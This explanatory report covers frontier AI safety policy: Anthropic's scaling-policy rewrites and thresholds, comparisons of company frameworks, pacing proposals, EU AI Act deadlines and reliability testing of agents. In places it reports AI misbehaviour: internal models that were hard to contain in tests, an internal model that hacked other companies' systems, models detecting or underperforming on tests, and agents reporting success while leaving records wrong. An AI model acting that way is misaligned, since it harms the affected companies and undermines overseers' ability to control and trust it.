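| If safeguards are not ready | An implied pause in development and deployment | No promise to pause |
| Safeguards for future models | Levels set two steps ahead, though never clearly defined | Set for the next capability threshold only |
| Security against theft by states | A company commitment at higher levels | A recommendation to the whole industry |
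| Level 3 protections | In force | Kept, whatever competitors do |
| Safety goals | Requirements for each level | A public roadmap of non-binding goals, which Anthropic grades itself |
| Risk assessment | Reports on individual models | A report on overall risk every three to six months, including some internal models |

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen.

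Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the higher levels of its policy alone. The research organisation RAND ranks the security of model weights on a scale whose top level, 5, is meant to stop the most capable state attackers. RAND describes this level as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its own higher levels loosely enough to meet them, but it thought that would undermine the policy. It had also expected governments to act as the danger became clearer, but US politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

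Williams and Freund also argue that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because the declaration could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

The timing supports that concern. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. If the model had crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have had to argue in writing that it had dealt with the most immediate risks from misaligned models. Version 3.0 dropped both the threshold and the requirement, although Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

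#### What critics said

Anthropic's policy always had an escape clause, but some critics complained that the company had let people believe the pause was binding. The 2023 version of the clause applied only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version was much broader, and let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection.

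Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the rewrite. They think it makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models that pose unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises but not the new reports. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

Williams and Freund became more positive after considering the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, but it believed this would have left it unable to do safety research. It could also have kept the promise and used the escape clause, but then it would have been tempted to describe the added risk as small. Williams and Freund prefer a company that admits it will not pause. But they think Anthropic could have made more binding promises without giving up much, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it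 deploys models above a certain capability.

Their preference for honesty is reasonable, but a promise that a company withdraws as the threshold approaches gives other people little basis for planning. If competitors will not pause, the remedy is a rule that binds them too. Williams and Freund therefore argue that Anthropic should press harder for regulation.

Anthropic meets its duties under state law through its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so it can revise the policy without changing the framework.

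### Rewriting a threshold that models had reached

Anthropic amended the policy four more times by July. In April it clarified that it could pause whenever it chose. Later that month it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

The May amendment changed the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The old wording covered models that could "significantly help" expert teams make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic acknowledged in its April documentation for Claude Opus 4.7 that this model and many others already met that wording, read literally. The company concluded that the wording poorly matched the danger it had in mind, and that Opus 4.7 had not crossed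 the threshold it had intended.

Under the current text, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model crosses the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to do what would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. This is clearer than the old wording, "significantly help". It also sets a higher bar than the old wording did if read literally, and Anthropic made the change after models had reached the lower bar.

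### The threshold Anthropic met in November

Version 3.4 also has a threshold for AI that automates AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company also crosses it if there is a "dramatic acceleration", in which AI progress runs at twice its normal rate and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

A developer doubles its rate of progress when it makes two years' progress in one. Suppose that more computing power and better algorithms together normally multiply a developer's effective resources by 9 each year. Two such years would multiply them by 9 × 9, or 81, so doubling the rate would mean an 81-fold increase in a single year. A doubling meets the threshold if Anthropic either observes it or expects it.

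In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Five days earlier, the independent evaluator METR had estimated that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled.

Crossing the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop training. Under version 3.4, the company's plan at this point is to:

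- run ambitious research projects on security
- keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for problems
- assess its models' alignment systematically
- find weaknesses in its safeguards better than the participants in its bug bounty programmes do
- publish risk reports that at least one independent outside expert has reviewed

The outside review is the consequence that outsiders can check most easily. The security research had already begun by April.

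Anthropic recommends much more for the industry as a whole at this threshold. It says each developer should make a strong argument that even attackers backed by leading states could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models themselves are unlikely to cause one. Anthropic does not commit to meeting that standard unilaterally. Before version 3.0, a comparable finding would have required higher-level safeguards or a pause, unless the company used its escape clause.

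In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) had drawn a similar conclusion from the original October filing. He read the filing to mean that Anthropic would accept evaluators working inside the company but would slow development only as part of an industry-wide effort.

A company that waits to observe a doubling may have little time left to prepare, so it helps to act when the company expects one. But outsiders can't easily check what a company expects, and the company could use its discretion to conclude that it expects nothing unusual.

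### Models held back from release

Two weeks after Anthropic's statement, *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) reported that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and the internal models had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

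OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

Anthropic's point implies that a commitment's default has to cover internal use as well as release. A promise not to release a dangerous model protects the public from customers who would misuse it, but not from a model that causes harm while its developer is using it, as an internal OpenAI model did when it hacked into other companies' systems.

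### How company frameworks compare

Anthropic's policy is one of the more detailed examples. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria in four equally weighted categories. Most of the criteria were adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, and two others checked that the scores were consistent.

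| Company | Overall | Governance | Reducing risks | Identifying risks | Analysing risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 11% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| Median of all 12 | 18% | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% |
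| Best score on every criterion combined | 51% | 75% | 54% | 47% | 28% |

The last row describes an imaginary company that copies the best existing practice on each point. It would score 75% on governance, against a median of 20%, so most companies could improve a lot by copying their competitors. Copying would help much less with risk analysis, where the best practices combined reach only 28%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while risk analysis for frontier AI may need methods that researchers are still developing. If so, companies have little reason to delay governance work.

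The results are especially weak on risk tolerance, which is the most risk a company will accept. A full statement would give both the severity of a harm and the highest probability of it the company will accept, but no company gives both. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but it does not name an acceptable probability. Without one, nobody can work out whether a safeguard reduces the risk enough.

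The "then" half of the commitments is also vague. No company states a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum rate of successful jailbreaks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI shared the best score, 50%, for policies to halt development when safeguards fall short. xAI promised only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system".

A draft of xAI's framework included specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which the company released in July 2025, exceeded them on cyber tests. The final framework, published in August, left the thresholds out.

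Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written commitments, not their conduct, so a careful company with a short document could score poorly. The scores also involve judgement, and the researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The researchers assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so its score of 34% doesn't reflect the later rewrite.

### Common thresholds

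A company with a strict threshold may lose business to a company with a loose one. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose common minimum thresholds with a shared way of measuring them. Companies could still set stricter thresholds.

For misuse, they start from expected harm. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the damage a successful attack causes. They calculate this with and without AI, and the difference is the harm that AI adds.

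Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 1% succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $10 million a year. If AI raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 2%, the expected harm rises to $30 million, so AI adds $20 million. The last step adjusts for how the developer releases the model. If limiting access to vetted customers cuts exposure to a tenth, the added harm falls to $2 million.

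#### Cyberattacks

A model crosses the proposed cyber threshold if it completes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network at least once with a budget of 100 million tokens (the small units of text that a model processes).

Two models released in April 2026 show why a common threshold would matter. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI classified the model's cyber capability as "High" under its own framework, added safeguards and restricted some access. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold and so required no response. Under the common threshold, both companies would have had to strengthen their safeguards.

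Anterola and colleagues also estimate the harm in dollars. In their illustration, releasing the most advanced models to the public adds about $68 billion a year in cyber damage, compared with the $1 billion they use as a reference point. Most of that comes from common crimes such as phishing, but about $18 billion remains without them. The estimate excludes AI's help to defenders.

Many of the inputs are the researchers' own assumptions, so the exact figures mean little. The researchers make a strong claim only about public access. Whether vetted access would be safe enough depends on how well the vetting and monitoring work, which somebody would have to audit. Only internal use falls clearly below their limit, but the calculation leaves out harm that an internal model causes by itself and counts only misuse by people.

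#### Biological weapons and AI research

The method does not yet produce a number for biological weapons. An attacker has to complete several stages, from planning to delivery, and the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. If an attacker has a 1% chance of getting through one unavoidable stage, the overall chance can't exceed 1%, however much a chatbot helps with the others.

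Existing tests mostly measure how much AI helps with planning and some laboratory work. Researchers have no agreed tests of how much it helps with stabilising or spreading an agent. A regulator can use this information to decide which tests to fund first.

For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues measure the rate of progress instead of harm. An assessor establishes the normal trend and checks whether a new model departs from it. This resembles Anthropic's threshold, except that an outside assessor could apply the same procedure to every company.

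### Pacing as a conditional rule

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies urged Washington to back international work on tools that could "pace" the automation of AI development. Pacing means controlling when developers reach more dangerous capabilities. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes four ways for the government to do this within the US. It recommends starting with the simplest and choosing either the second or the third.

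| Option | Rule | What a regulator must observe | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers, or leave it idle | How each company uses its chips | Companies can prepare training data for later |
| Minimum shares | For example, 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research | Whether the customer work is genuine, whether the company trains on it, and whether the research is public | Some safety research also improves capabilities |
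| Older models only | AI may help with AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier | Training dates, and what each model is working on | Auditors have to decide what counts as AI research |
| Risk ceiling | Each company stays below a maximum monthly risk | Models, safeguards, incidents and plans, in enough detail to forecast the risk | The result depends on the assessors' judgement |

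Under the second option, auditors don't have to distinguish safety research from capability research. The company has to publish the research, so if it uses this computing power to improve capabilities, it pays the full cost and its competitors share the benefit. Publication also has a drawback, because researchers may avoid experiments on the company's best models if publishing the results would reveal secrets. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a share of about 5%, allow some redactions and raise the share if the arrangement works.

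The risk ceiling is the group's ideal because it rewards a company for being safer, not just slower. The group's example, which Gan's model of ceilings and deadlines drew on, caps the risk of an irreversible AI takeover at about 1% a month. For three companies each at that ceiling for 18 months, the total risk is about 40%. US aviation rules, by comparison, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

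Fixed shares of computing power are easier to check and harder to misuse than assessors' judgments. They apply equally to every company, whereas a government could pressure assessors to punish a company it dislikes.

#### When pacing would start

The AI Futures Project would begin aggressive pacing around the "Automated Coder" milestone, when companies would rather lay off all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for this milestone range from 2027 to 2030. They warn that by the time people agree AI has reached it, AI may have passed more dangerous ones. They would therefore try moderate versions of pacing immediately, such as reserving 5–20% of computing power for safety research.

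IFP explicitly treats pacing as an if-then rule. The government would first identify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power to products and customer services, safety research, or strengthening society's defences. IFP does not think the evidence justifies this yet, but it wants the federal body CAISI to prepare guidelines in advance.

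To apply such a rule, a regulator would have to know how much research AI does inside each company, how often humans review it, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones. It would also need a reliable measure of progress. In August 2026, Anthropic's own benchmarks suggested that its Mythos models had started a faster trend, while independent benchmarks from Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up.

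IFP would rely on companies to publish most of this information voluntarily. That is a weak basis for a threshold, because the company closest to the threshold has the most to lose from disclosure. IFP's proposal to place CAISI staff inside the companies would help more.

#### If China does not slow down

A domestic rule leaves foreign developers free to continue. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead over China at about four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn from American models and algorithms. The United States could use that year to improve safety and security, and speed up again if China was about to overtake it. This national escape clause has the same weakness as a company's, because the government has to judge a competitor's progress from outside.

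IFP thinks domestic enforcement is possible today through the threat of legal action. International limits would need better ways to verify how other countries use their chips, and IFP says barely 50 people worldwide work on that problem.

### Drafting a clause

A legislature that wanted to apply the common cyber threshold might write:

> If a model completes the full simulated network attack at least once in 60 attempts, its developer may give access only to vetted customers, and must monitor and log all internal use. Wider release may begin once testers have spent 200 hours without finding a general way around the safeguards. The national AI institute runs both tests. Only the regulator may grant exceptions, for at most 90 days each, and it must publish its reasons.

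The clause contains all five parts, and its specific numbers are meant to prevent disputes. If it instead took effect when a model "significantly helps" attackers, a developer could argue that its model's help was not significant, as the dispute over Opus 4.7 suggests.

The number of attempts matters too. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 60% chance of failing all 10 attempts in a short test, so the rule probably wouldn't apply to it. With 60 attempts, that chance falls to about 5%. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the test. The institute would therefore need permission to train the model further on similar tasks, which can bring out hidden abilities.

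A model may cross the threshold before the required safeguard exists. In the British tests published in December 2025, testers needed only hours to get round the safeguards, so no system they tried would have passed a 200-hour test. This clause keeps the restriction in place until a safeguard passes, whereas a clause requiring only "appropriate safeguards" would let the developer install the best available and release the model. The restriction will be expensive for the developer, and the legislature should expect requests to weaken the clause as soon as it takes effect.

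An exception for competitors' conduct can defeat the clause. If each developer could drop its safeguards whenever a competitor was about to release a similar model without them, two companies at the same stage could each cite the other and both release without safeguards. A national law avoids this among domestic companies by binding them all and letting the regulator decide when the exception applies. If the competitor is foreign, the regulator would need its own evidence of what the competitor's model can do, because a domestic developer that wants the exception has a reason to exaggerate.

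## Setting legal deadlines before standards exist

A legal duty can start when AI reaches a capability threshold, but most laws set a date instead, and legislators often choose it before anyone has settled how to comply. The European Union's AI Act set August 2026 as the start of most of its rules for high-risk AI systems, and legislators expected technical standards to be ready by then. The standards were late, and a new law that took effect six days before the deadline moved it to December 2027.

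### What a harmonised standard does

EU product laws usually state a goal and leave the engineering details to standards. The AI Act, for instance, requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but doesn't specify how the maker of recruitment software should measure accuracy or how much is enough. A harmonised standard supplies those details. Once the European Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply, and a regulator who disagrees has to rebut that presumption. Companies can use another method, but then they have to show that it meets the law.

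This approach works well for lifts and toys, because engineers already agree on most of what goes into the standards. With AI, the drafting committees had to settle questions that researchers still dispute, such as how to test a system's robustness.

The Act defines two groups of high-risk systems, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples of both. Stand-alone systems are used for purposes listed in the law, such as scoring exams, sorting job applications and deciding who gets a loan. Embedded systems are safety components of products, such as surgical robots, that already have their own safety laws.

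Some makers of embedded systems can assess their own products, but only if they apply harmonised standards, or substitute rules written by the Commission, that cover all the requirements. Otherwise they need an outside assessment body. The lack of standards therefore increased demand for these bodies, which member states were also late in designating.

### How the deadline moved

More than a year before the Act was final, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, records two missed deadlines. The adoption dates below come from the Official Journal's text of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act.

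| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards, with a deadline of April 2025 |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the AI Act |
| April 2025 | The standards bodies miss the deadline |
| June 2025 | The Commission extends it to August 2025 |
| August 2025 | The standards bodies miss the new deadline |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes to delay the high-risk duties |
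| 16 and 29 June 2026 | Parliament, then the Council of member states, approve a delay |
| 27 July 2026 | The amending regulation enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | Original start for stand-alone systems |
| October 2026 | The standards bodies publish one standard |
| 2 December 2027 | New start for stand-alone systems |
| 2 August 2028 | New start for embedded systems, a year later than planned |

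The first standard, on quality management (how a company organises and documents its work), took 41 months from the original request. The requested standards on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity were still in development. This order is what one would expect if process rules need less new science than rules about how a system performs. But a single case can't establish a pattern, and the quality management standard could also draw on older standards.

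The Act already allowed the Commission to write "common specifications" if standards were late. These give the same presumption of compliance as the standards, but they were not ready either. They only help as a backup if the Commission starts preparing them before the standards are late.

### Duties that kept their dates

The amendment postponed the requirements for high-risk systems and left most of the Act on schedule.

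| Duty | Start |
|---|---|
| Eight banned practices, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Most remaining rules, and enforcement of the rules in force | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for those already on the market |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |

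The last row is a new ban, which legislators added in the same regulation that delayed the high-risk duties. It took effect about four months after the regulation did, without a harmonised standard to support it. The ban covers any app whose purpose is to undress people in photographs. It also covers a general image generator if it foreseeably produces such material and lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. According to the regulation's preamble, adequate safeguards match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood.

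Legislators can impose a substantive rule before a standard exists if they are willing to let regulators and courts judge what is adequate. That judgement is easier when everyone can recognise the harm in a single image. Bias in recruitment software, by contrast, appears only across many applicants, so a court would first have to decide how to measure it.

### A code of practice in place of a standard

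Developers of general-purpose models have had legal duties since August 2025, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested a standard for them. It points developers to a Code of Practice instead.

Independent experts drafted the code between September 2024 and July 2025, with comments from companies, researchers and campaign groups. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the most capable models. Its signatories agree to write a safety framework, assess severe risks and report serious incidents, much as the American state laws require. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

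The code appeared about three weeks before the duties began, which left developers little time to adapt. But the code took about ten months to draft, far less time than the first high-risk standard. Developers also had a year to practise complying, because the Commission could not fine them until August 2026.

The code has less legal force than a standard. Developers can use an approved code to show how they comply, but following it creates no presumption that they have complied. The amendment also removed the Commission's power to make the code binding on every developer. Meta can still comply in its own way but must explain how.

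This arrangement suits a field where methods change quickly, because experts can revise a code without asking Parliament to amend the law. It also means a company can follow the code carefully and still lose a case. Experts also can't write a test into the code if none exists yet, as with loss of control.

### Three ways to set a start date

Legislators can set a fixed date for a duty to start, start it when the standards are ready, or wait for the standards but set a final deadline. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) takes the third approach. The Commission would first formally decide that enough support was available. The duties would then start six months later for stand-alone systems, and no later than 2 December 2027. For embedded systems, they would start 12 months after the decision, and no later than 2 August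 2028.

| Start date | Main advantage | Main weakness | Supporters in the EU debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Everyone can plan for the same day | The day may arrive before the standards | Parliament, the Council and the technology lobby CCIA Europe |
| When standards are ready | No company has to comply without a standard | The duty may never start | SMEunited, which represents small businesses, and two telecoms groups |
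| When ready, with a final limit | The duty can start early but can't slip forever | Companies learn the exact day late | The Commission |

*Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, describes the lobby groups' positions. The telecoms groups wanted a full year between the standards becoming available and the duties taking effect.

If a law's start date depends only on when standards are finished, companies that dislike the law could postpone it by working slowly, because companies help write the standards. Setting a latest possible start date limits how much they can gain from delay.

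The Commission's version was less predictable. The law firm William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025) advised clients to keep preparing for the original deadline, since nobody knew when the standards would be ready or whether the proposal would pass. The Commission could also have based its decision on its own guidelines instead of standards, so companies would have had to predict its judgement as well as when the standards would be finished.

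Parliament and the Council both replaced the mechanism with fixed dates. Parliament said in its *Artificial Intelligence Act* press release that its aim was "predictability and legal certainty". Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed digital omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the same concern to both institutions.

They chose the same dates that the Commission had proposed as final limits, giving up only the chance of an earlier start. Under the Commission's plan, the duties for stand-alone systems would have started early only if the Commission had declared the support ready before 2 June 2027. With one standard out by October 2026, that was possible but unlikely. In return, companies got a known date, which seems a reasonable trade.

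However, a fixed date makes planning easier only if companies believe it will hold. August 2026 was also a fixed date, and companies had to prepare for it until the final weeks. Those that prepared early spent money that slower competitors could postpone spending. If the standards are late again in 2027, many companies will expect another extension. Under the preamble to the amendment, the Commission is to have the supporting material ready "in due time", but there is no penalty or interim deadline.

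Lawmakers could reduce this problem by setting deadlines for the preparations too. For example, the law might require the Commission to publish common specifications a year before the duties start if the standards bodies have not finished by then. Companies would then have specifications to follow even if the standards were never finished.

### What the delay bought

The argument for the delay is that companies would otherwise have paid twice, first to comply with their own reading of the law and then to adapt to the standard. Many would also have had no regulator to ask, because member states were slow to set up their authorities. Niestadt reports that the Commission estimated the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million.

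That estimate covers administrative costs and doesn't subtract the harm to people whom a faulty system wrongly rejects for a job or a loan during the delay. The Commission made no separate impact assessment, on the grounds that the amendments were technical. Consumer and human rights groups objected that the delay would leave people with less protection.

The law scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo also criticised the delay, but for a different reason. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she argues that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and a later deadline leaves those demands mostly unchanged. Her criticism is compatible with that of the consumer groups, because a delay can leave people unprotected for 16 months and still not make the rules workable.

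The value of the extra time depends on how the standards bodies use it. In October 2025 they shortened their procedure so that a draft could skip the final formal vote, and the first standard followed a year later. By December 2026 they had 12 months left to finish the rest, and companies need part of that time to adapt.

Some effects of the delay will last longer than 16 months. The Act exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties start, unless their design changes significantly. A company that launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 can keep selling that version without meeting the requirements. The delay therefore exempts more systems and gives companies a reason to launch early and then leave the design alone. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. Many exemptions may not last, because software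 makers update their products often, but a maker could postpone a useful safety improvement to keep its exemption.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City began enforcing a requirement for bias audits of hiring tools while auditors were still working out how to do them. Local Law 144, which the city council passed in 2021, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The city postponed enforcement twice while it wrote the detailed rules, and started enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

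The auditor's main measurement is the "impact ratio", which is each group's selection rate divided by that of the group the tool selects most often. If a tool selects 40% of men and 28% of women, the women's impact ratio is 28 divided by 40, or 0.70. American regulators have used such ratios since the 1970s and commonly treat a figure below 0.80 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool.

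The city's rules also left the law's coverage unsettled. They cover a tool only if it largely determines the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. An employer whose managers make the final choice can often conclude that the law doesn't apply.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Fewer than 5% of the employers had published an audit. The researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer without a report might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool fell outside the rules, or might have ignored the rules.

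Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work*. They concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime, partly because it didn't clearly define the tools or what makes an auditor independent. Auditors also struggled to get the data they needed from employers and software vendors.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's first two years of enforcing the law. The responsible city department had received only two complaints. It had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The auditors also made test calls to the city's 311 line with complaints about hiring tools, and three-quarters of those calls never reached the department.

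New York's law led some employers to publish figures that job applicants had never been able to see, and it gave auditors experience. But it is hard to blame the poor results on missing science alone. The city had a usable measurement and a firm date, yet it got few audits because employers could decide whether the law covered them and the city rarely checked. A finished EU standard would not solve either problem.

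### Limits that carmakers could not yet meet

Legislators sometimes set a deadline that nobody can yet meet, so that companies have to invent a way to meet it. This is called technology forcing, and the best-known case is the US Clean Air Act of 1970. Congress required carmakers to cut hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide emissions from new cars by 90% from 1970 levels by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxide emissions by 90% from 1971 levels by 1976. Companies risked a fine of up to $10,000 for each non-compliant car they sold.

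The Act allowed one extension of a year, for carmakers that could show that the technology was not available and that they had tried in good faith to develop it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) refused the first requests in 1972. A court told the agency to reconsider, and in 1973 the agency granted the extension but imposed interim limits. Congress and the EPA then postponed the full limits several more times.

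| Pollutant | Limit after the 90% cut | Original model year | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 grams per mile | 1975 | Took effect in 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 grams per mile | 1975 | Took effect in 1981, with waivers for some models |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 grams per mile | 1976 | Congress relaxed it to 1.0 from 1981; a limit of 0.4 began to apply in 1994 |

Carmakers missed every original deadline, but emissions fell anyway. The interim limits for 1975 were 1.5 grams of hydrocarbons and 15 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, 63% and 56% below the 1970 baseline. To meet them, carmakers fitted most new cars with catalytic converters, which turn exhaust pollutants into less harmful gases. The EPA estimates that new cars are now about 99% cleaner than 1970 models for common pollutants, although later, stricter rules account for part of that.

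Gerard and Lave (2005), in *Implementing Technology-Forcing Policies*, attribute the new technology partly to the credible threat of EPA enforcement and to competition between carmakers. Leaded petrol ruins catalytic converters, a problem no carmaker could solve alone, so the EPA required larger petrol stations to sell unleaded fuel from July 1974, in time for the 1975 models.

The interim limits are the most useful part of the American design for a planner. Carmakers that got more time still had to install the best equipment available, whereas the EU postponed all its high-risk requirements together. The EU could have started the record-keeping and documentation duties in August 2026 and delayed only those that depend on unsettled tests. Companies would have had to repeat some work, but regulators would have had records to learn from.

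### Why exhaust is easier to regulate than AI

Congress could demand a 90% cut in car emissions because engineers could measure them. A technician runs a car through a set driving cycle on rollers, collects the exhaust and weighs the pollutants. Another laboratory can repeat the test and get much the same result. Nobody can write an equivalent limit for the risk that a model escapes its developer's control, because there is no agreed unit for measuring it. If a legislature demanded a 90% cut in that risk, developers could satisfy the requirement by choosing a favourable test.

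Carmakers also had a promising approach to work on. Chemists understood what catalysts do, and suppliers were already developing them, so the open questions were mostly about cost and durability. By contrast, AI researchers don't know whether a reliable way to detect hidden objectives in a model is two years away or 20. A deadline can speed up work on a known approach, but if there isn't one, companies may only make excuses or pretend to comply.

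Even a good measurement can fail if the product can detect the test. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected laboratory conditions and turned the emission controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers exposed the problem by driving cars fitted with portable instruments. AI models can increasingly detect tests too, but there is no comparable instrument for measuring a model's intentions.

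Technology forcing is more plausible for narrow failures that testers can count. For instance, a law could set a date by which a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons must withstand 200 hours of expert testing. It could also copy the rest of the American design by setting an interim limit from the first day and allowing one extension for developers that can show they tried to meet the deadline.

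## Using reliability engineering and mixed teams while alignment is unsolved

Reliability engineering is a set of methods for measuring, predicting and reducing how often a system fails to perform as required. Engineers developed it for aircraft, power stations and other machines, and most of it works without a solution to alignment. Testers can use it to measure how often a chatbot gives dangerous help or an agent refunds the wrong customer, identify which of the agent's actions could hurt someone, and check whether a safeguard stops them. They can't use it to show that an AI system has good goals, because nobody can measure the system's intentions.

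### Deciding what counts as a failure

Calling an agent "99% reliable" means little on its own. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions it covers, and documented evidence.

Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle refunds. Its required function is to refund the right amount to the right customer when the shop's policy allows it, and to refuse otherwise. If the shop checks only whether customers got their money, it won't notice if the agent also accesses other people's accounts. Pan and colleagues would count that as a failure even if the refund was correct. They would also count an agent as successful if it noticed that it lacked information and passed the case to a person.

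The conditions might be that the request is in English, the order is under $500 and the current refund policy applies. If the shop changes the model, the instructions or the software the agent uses, it has to retest whatever the change could affect. Retesting is a heavier burden for AI than for most machines because developers replace their models so often.

### How reliable AI agents are

Many benchmarks give an agent one attempt at each task, so they can't distinguish an agent that always completes the same half of its tasks from one that completes each task half the time. Several studies from 2026 therefore had agents attempt each task several times.

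In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 attempts at each of 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. Software then checked the company's records, so an agent couldn't pass just by reporting that it had finished.

| Model | Average success on one attempt | Tasks completed on all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
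| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Qwen completed 89% of the tasks at least once, so a company that saw only its best attempts would badly overestimate it.

The result for Opus 5 is more encouraging than it looks, because its failures cluster on particular tasks. If it had a 66.5% chance of success on every attempt at every task, it would complete only about one task in 3,500 all 20 times, but it did so for nearly half. A company could find the tasks its agent handles dependably and give it only those. For a dangerous task, though, 20 successes in a row are weak evidence of dependability, since an agent that fails 10% of the time still has a 12% chance of producing such a run.

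On average, about 80% of a model's failures came from mishandling a tool, for example by carrying on after a failed lookup as if it had worked. Another 10% left the records wrong, sometimes while the agent reported success.

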